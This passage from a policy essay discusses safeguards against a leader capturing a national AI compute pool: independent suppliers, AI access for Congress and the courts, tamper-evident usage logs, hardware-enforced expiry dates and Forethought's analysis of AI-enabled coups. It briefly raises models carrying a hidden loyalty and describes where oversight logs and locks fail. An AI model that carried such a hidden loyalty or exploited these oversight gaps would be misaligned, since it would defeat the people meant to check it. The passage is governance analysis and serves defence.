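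An agency could stop using a supplier within weeks. The supplier would know immediately and could complain publicly or sue, though Anthropic's lawsuits had not restored the Pentagon's use of Claude by December 2026. A law requiring at least two independent suppliers for the army and the intelligence agencies would make it harder to drop one without replacing it.

### AI for legislators, judges and auditors

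Forethought recommends sharing advanced AI with several independent groups and building up technical expertise in the legislature. The law governing a pool could give Congress, the courts and the auditors every model on the day executive branch officials receive it, along with a fixed share of the chips. On the earlier assumptions, 1 percent of a million-chip pool could run 200,000 agents. The agents could search documents for illegal orders, check legal arguments or test the government's claims about an emergency.

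If the chips stayed in the pool's data centres, the pool's operators could read Congress's questions or cut off its access in seconds. Congress would be safer with its own data centre. The hardware that Petrie and colleagues describe could also let a developer give someone else permanent, private use of a model while preventing them from copying or altering it. Petrie and colleagues proposed this for rival countries, but it would suit a legislature equally well.

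Having the same model doesn't help the overseers if it has a hidden loyalty to the president, so they would also need one from another supplier. The law would also have to give minority parties their own access. Otherwise a president's allies in Congress could control the legislature's AI as well as its committees.

### Records that outsiders can read

Overseers could examine a log of who used the pool, for what job and with whose approval. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage in which nobody can change an entry once it is written, with several copies in different places. If Congress and a court each held a live copy, the operators couldn't alter past entries unnoticed. They could still stop recording at any moment, but overseers would be able to see the gap.

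Complete records would be too large for inspectors to read in full. Twenty million agents that each produced 50 tokens a second would write a billion tokens a second. If a chip could read 1,000 tokens a second, reading everything would take a million chips, as many as the pool itself has. Chips can usually read faster than they write, so the real number would be lower, but inspectors would still have to rely on samples. At 1,000 tokens a second each, the 10,000 chips in Congress's 1 percent share could read one token in every hundred.

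Records of training are harder to keep. Banerjee and Aarne would like developers to save a model after every training step, but they expect storage to be a serious obstacle. A model with 5 trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 10 terabytes, so saving it 100,000 times would take a million terabytes. Auditors might have to settle for occasional copies and a full record of the training data.

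Senior people can also get around internal controls. Banerjee and Aarne warn that executives often have authority to override security rules, can pass off unusual access as a business need, and may influence the people who review it. Logs should therefore go directly to people outside the project. Those people also need a legal right to report what they find, which Senator Wyden lacked when he knew about the phone records.

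### Expiry dates

Even if overseers find abuse, a leader may ignore them. An expiry date would make the leader return to Congress for permission. For example, Congress could authorise the pool for a year and require a new vote to continue it. Opponents then wouldn't have to override a veto to end it.

But renewal can become routine, as it has for the Defense Production Act. Legislators would find it hard to let a pool expire if that would shut down the country's cyber defences, so a leader would have a strong reason to make more of the government depend on the pool.

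The law could reduce this pressure by returning the chips to their owners while ordinary services keep running. Aarne and Petrie suggest that guarantee processors could always allow some approved kinds of work, such as running models that inspectors have found to be safe. Only large training runs and the government's special uses would have to stop.

Hardware could also enforce the date. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, each version of the guarantee processor's software expires after a set time, perhaps three months. All the approvers must sign new rules, but a majority can extend the old ones, so one holdout can't shut down the chips. A leader who lost the support of that majority would be unable to use the chips within three months, and no court order would be needed. The same hardware could keep the model weights encrypted, so that officials couldn't simply move the models elsewhere.

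But if the leader controlled the majority, the majority could keep extending the rules for as long as the leader wanted. An expiry date gives other people a regular chance to refuse an extension, but that helps little if they are too loyal or too frightened to refuse.

### What would stop a project from ignoring its safeguards

In a note for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar asked what would stop a powerful project from ignoring its checks. They later gave a partial answer, with Finnveden, in Forethought's paper on AI-enabled coups. They accept that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but say that some, including government oversight and technically enforced terms of service, "cannot be unilaterally removed". They add that other safeguards would be harder to remove if they worked efficiently and people understood the reasons for them, and that some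 leaders might never think of seizing power unless they saw a clear opportunity.

The two examples of lasting safeguards fit a private company better than a national pool. Government oversight constrains a chief executive, who can't abolish it, but a president can dismiss inspectors. Terms of service protect people when the supplier is independent of the user, and in a national pool the government might be both supplier and user. The point about opportunity applies more widely, since three unwilling keyholders and a visible log could discourage a leader who was only tempted.

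The best available way to prevent capture is for outsiders to control something the project needs and can't quickly replace, such as the signatures its chips require, an independently trained model that could expose the project's own, or the next delivery of hardware. Outsiders would have little leverage over a project that already had enough chips, had automated its staff and could get by without new money, so the safeguards would have to work before it reached that point. A lock that takes six months to break is useful if enough judges, legislators and soldiers are still willing and able to act within that time.

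Leaders might agree to such limits while they are unsure who will control the AI. Forethought thinks that even the most powerful have good reason to support strong protections then. The two parties are about to split control of Congress and the presidency, so neither can be confident of controlling a pool for long, and both have some reason to want limits that would also bind the other.

Timing may be the hardest part. A president could try to allocate chips under the Defense Production Act within days of a crisis, while the strongest hardware locks may be years away. If the government created the pool first and promised to add the locks later, installing them would require the agreement of a leader who already had the power they were meant to limit.
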